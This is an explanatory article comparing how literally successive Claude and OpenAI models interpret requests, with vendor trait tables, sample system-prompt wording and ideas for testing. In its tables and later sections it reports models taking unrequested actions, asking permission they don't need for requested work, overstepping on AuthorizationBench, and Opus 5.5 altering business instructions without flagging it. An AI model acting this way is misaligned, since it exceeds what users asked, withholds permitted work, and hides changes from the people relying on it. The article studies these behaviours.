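| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | More literal | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Literal, especially at low effort | Doesn't infer unstated requests | | Keeps to the request at low and medium effort |
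| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Literal, especially at low effort | Doesn't infer unstated requests | | Keeps to the request at low and medium effort |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Responds well to brief instructions | Does better when it knows the reason | Occasionally asks for permission it doesn't need | Occasionally takes unrequested actions |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | May apply a stated limit literally | May apply its own view of the task | | Can add steps |
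| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | | | Sometimes asks permission for requested work | Sometimes adds fixes, features and tests |

Neither company's models have moved steadily in one direction. Anthropic told customers who missed the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier versions that they might have to request it from the Claude 4 models of 2025. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 then tended to overengineer, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more literal, and Opus 5 could again expand the task. Developers may therefore have to change how they write prompts from one version to the next.

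The newest models have changed again. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out on September 28, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5. For Fable 5.2, the list includes approvals and "caution that builds up". These headings don't show the direction of the change. The corresponding list for Opus 5.5 covers effort, progress updates and refusals but not scope, which is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 still tends to expand tasks as Opus 5 did.

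The table leaves out Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta's Muse and the leading open-weight models because there seems to be no comparable account of how literally each version reads a request. This gap is not evidence that those models are more consistent.

### "Can you suggest some changes" as a product setting

According to Anthropic, if a user asks whether Claude can suggest some changes, it will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted them made. For a user who wants an edit, the company recommends "Change this function to improve its performance." This wording makes clear that the user wants a change rather than advice. It also indicates that the goal is speed rather than readability, since "performance" usually means speed.

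OpenAI addresses a different complaint, that Astra may stop too early. It offers developers wording that makes the model treat phrases such as "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work. Under this wording, the model shouldn't stop after confirming that it can help or proposing a plan.

Developers put such wording in the system prompt. The table lists predictions of what the programmer would get under several of the companies' sample instructions. These predictions are based only on the instructions' wording, since nobody appears to have published a test of them.

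| Standing instruction | From | Likely response to the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Make changes by default, and infer the most useful action if the intent is unclear | Anthropic | An edited function |
| Change files only when clearly instructed to | Anthropic | A list of suggestions |
| Work without asking, but answer a question with an assessment | Anthropic | A list of suggestions |
| Treat "can you..." as an instruction to act | OpenAI | A list or an edited function |

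The last row is uncertain because the instruction OpenAI wrote to remove one ambiguity can be read in two ways. Under one reading, the programmer's "Can you suggest" is an order to suggest changes, so a list is enough. Under the other, a list of changes is close to a plan, and the model isn't supposed to stop at a plan.

Two products built on the same Claude model could therefore treat the sentence in opposite ways. Users usually can't see the system prompt, so they may blame the model for a choice the developer made. They can avoid most of the problem by saying what they want back, as in "List some changes, but don't edit the file."

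Anthropic warns that its wording for unattended work, which makes Fable 5.1 act more readily, can also make it less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. Much of the effect comes from the opening statement that the user isn't watching and can't answer. A developer who uses this wording in a product where the user is watching needlessly loses useful questions. Fewer questions could also mean more unauthorized actions, since agents on AuthorizationBench, which tests for such actions, overstepped less often in runs where they asked the user something.

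As a compromise, OpenAI proposes that the model do all the work it can before asking permission. The user then approves a finished change instead of a description of one. For the programmer, the model could edit a separate copy of the function and show the differences. If the programmer only wanted suggestions, they can treat the edit as a suggestion and discard it, so a wrong guess does little harm. This works less well for tasks with no draft stage. OpenAI's sample wording also lets the model proceed without asking when the task "strongly implied" permission, and then the model is again relying on its own reading of the request.

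### What outside evidence adds

Few independent studies test these descriptions directly. The largest relevant comparison is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated scenarios in which a model can't fully satisfy two legitimate principles at once. They gave these to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored the values each response expressed. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

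Scenarios on which models disagreed strongly tended to be ones where the companies' written standards contradicted themselves or allowed several interpretations. Some differences between assistants may therefore appear where the developers never settled what the model should do, and the word "suggest" in a request could well be such a case.

The stress test is weaker evidence about everyday requests. The researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice between values, so the 70,000 cases don't show how often assistants differ when someone wants help with a function. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The test dates from 2025, so it can't confirm Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.7 and later models.

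The method in *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) could test those claims more directly. A language model read pairs of responses to the same prompts and proposed traits that distinguish one model from the other, such as friendliness or formality. A panel of model judges then scored each pair on each trait. A trait counted as useful only if the judges' scores agreed, it separated the two models, and it helped predict which response people preferred.

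In real conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, the traits predicted which model had written a response 80% of the time, but predicted which response people preferred only 61% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on both. Two assistants can therefore have recognizably different habits that only weakly predict which responses users prefer.

Researchers could use the same approach with traits chosen in advance, such as "asks before acting" or "adds something the user did not request". Running it on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with the same unclear prompts would show whether Anthropic's descriptions match what the models do. The judges would need to see the agent's actions as well as its final message, since an unrequested edit may not appear in the message.

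Arena, the public voting site, has a category for prompts that test instruction following, but its votes alone can't show whether Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 because they don't include voters' reasons. If voters preferred Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 may have done only what they literally asked when they wanted more, or Opus 4.6 may have written better answers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a separate label on each response.

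AlShikh found that Opus 5.5 often altered business instructions without flagging the change. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of Claude models becoming more literal, so labels like "more literal" should also account for unflagged changes.

### Why two assistants are hard to compare

A user who compares two assistants is comparing their system prompts as well as their models, and the system prompt can vary with the model even within one product. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic also says that Claude Code adds an instruction about delegating work on Opus 5, but only if the developer uses its standard system prompt. Someone who switches from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in Claude Code may therefore be changing the instructions along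 with the model.

Giving both models an identical prompt doesn't fully ensure a fair comparison. Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier versions. Earlier models may have needed a line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" to use the tool at all, but the same line can make these newer models use it too often. Testing with the old prompt would make the newer models look overeager, while a milder prompt might make the older ones look passive. A fair test would report results with both a shared prompt and the prompt each developer recommends.

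Effort settings cause a similar problem because they change how much a model does. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 does only what was asked at low and medium effort, while Fable 5 may tidy or restructure code unasked at higher effort. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.5 may search unnecessarily at high effort when a task has conflicting instructions or no clear stopping point.

Suppose model A adds unrequested work to 5% of tasks at medium effort and 20% at high effort, and model B does so on 10% and 30%. Model A adds unrequested work less often at both settings. But a tester who runs A at high effort and B at medium will find 20% for A and 10% for B, and conclude the opposite. Choosing settings with the same name doesn't reliably fix this, because the same name can mean different amounts of thinking. As a rough guide, Anthropic equates Sonnet 5 at medium effort with the older Sonnet 4.6 at high effort.

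Sometimes the user doesn't choose the model or its level of reasoning. Microsoft explains that GPT-5.1's Auto mode selects both for each request. When Fable 5's safety classifiers decline a request, developers can also have the system send it to Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic describes as literal.

Sonnet 4.6's overeager rates differed greatly across four products, which suggests that the software around an agent matters too. A company can later rewrite an assistant's system prompt, alter its tools or adjust its routing without renaming the model. A comparison from March may therefore be out of date by June, so it should record the date, the software version and the exact model identifier. Repeating a fixed set of requests every few weeks would at least detect such changes, but identifying their cause would require access to the company's records.

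### Which differences come from tuning?

Some differences don't come from tuning. When an added instruction makes Fable 5.1 stop adding extras, the prompt caused the change, because the model is the same. Likewise, when one model does more at high effort than at low effort, the effort setting caused the difference. Training still matters indirectly, because it determines how strongly a model responds to prompts and effort settings.

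Judging by the companies' own accounts, other differences probably do come from training. Anthropic says it trained the Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations did. OpenAI says Astra asks more questions because the company designed it to be a better collaborator. These statements are believable, since each company knows what it was trying to do, but neither identifies the stage of training responsible. More precise compliance could come from new examples to imitate, different preference judgements, or rewards for satisfying constraints that a program can check. In the Olmo experiments, rewards of this last kind raised compliance far more than preference tuning did.

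The cause of the change from GPT-5.0 to GPT-5.1 is harder to trace. Microsoft describes the change as a shift in how the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the models, interprets instructions. It also describes new behaviors in the model itself and a new way of choosing models and reasoning levels. Any of the three could make an agent merge two steps. A developer could narrow this down by calling both models directly, outside Copilot, with the same instructions and a fixed reasoning level. If the difference disappeared, the surrounding software would be the more likely cause.

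Opus 5's habit of expanding tasks is more likely to come from training, since Anthropic describes it as a trait of the model and not of a particular product. But Opus 5 may differ from Opus 4.8 in its pretraining, examples, preference data and rewards. Anthropic hasn't published the training recipe for either model, and OpenAI hasn't published one for Astra, so outsiders can't tell which change mattered.

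Researchers can measure how each stage of training changes the way a model reads requests if the training recipe is open. They could give the Olmo and Tülu versions from each stage the same few hundred unclear requests and count how often each version takes the words literally, asks for clarification, or does more than was asked. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the same test on their own intermediate models and publish the counts without revealing their data or methods.
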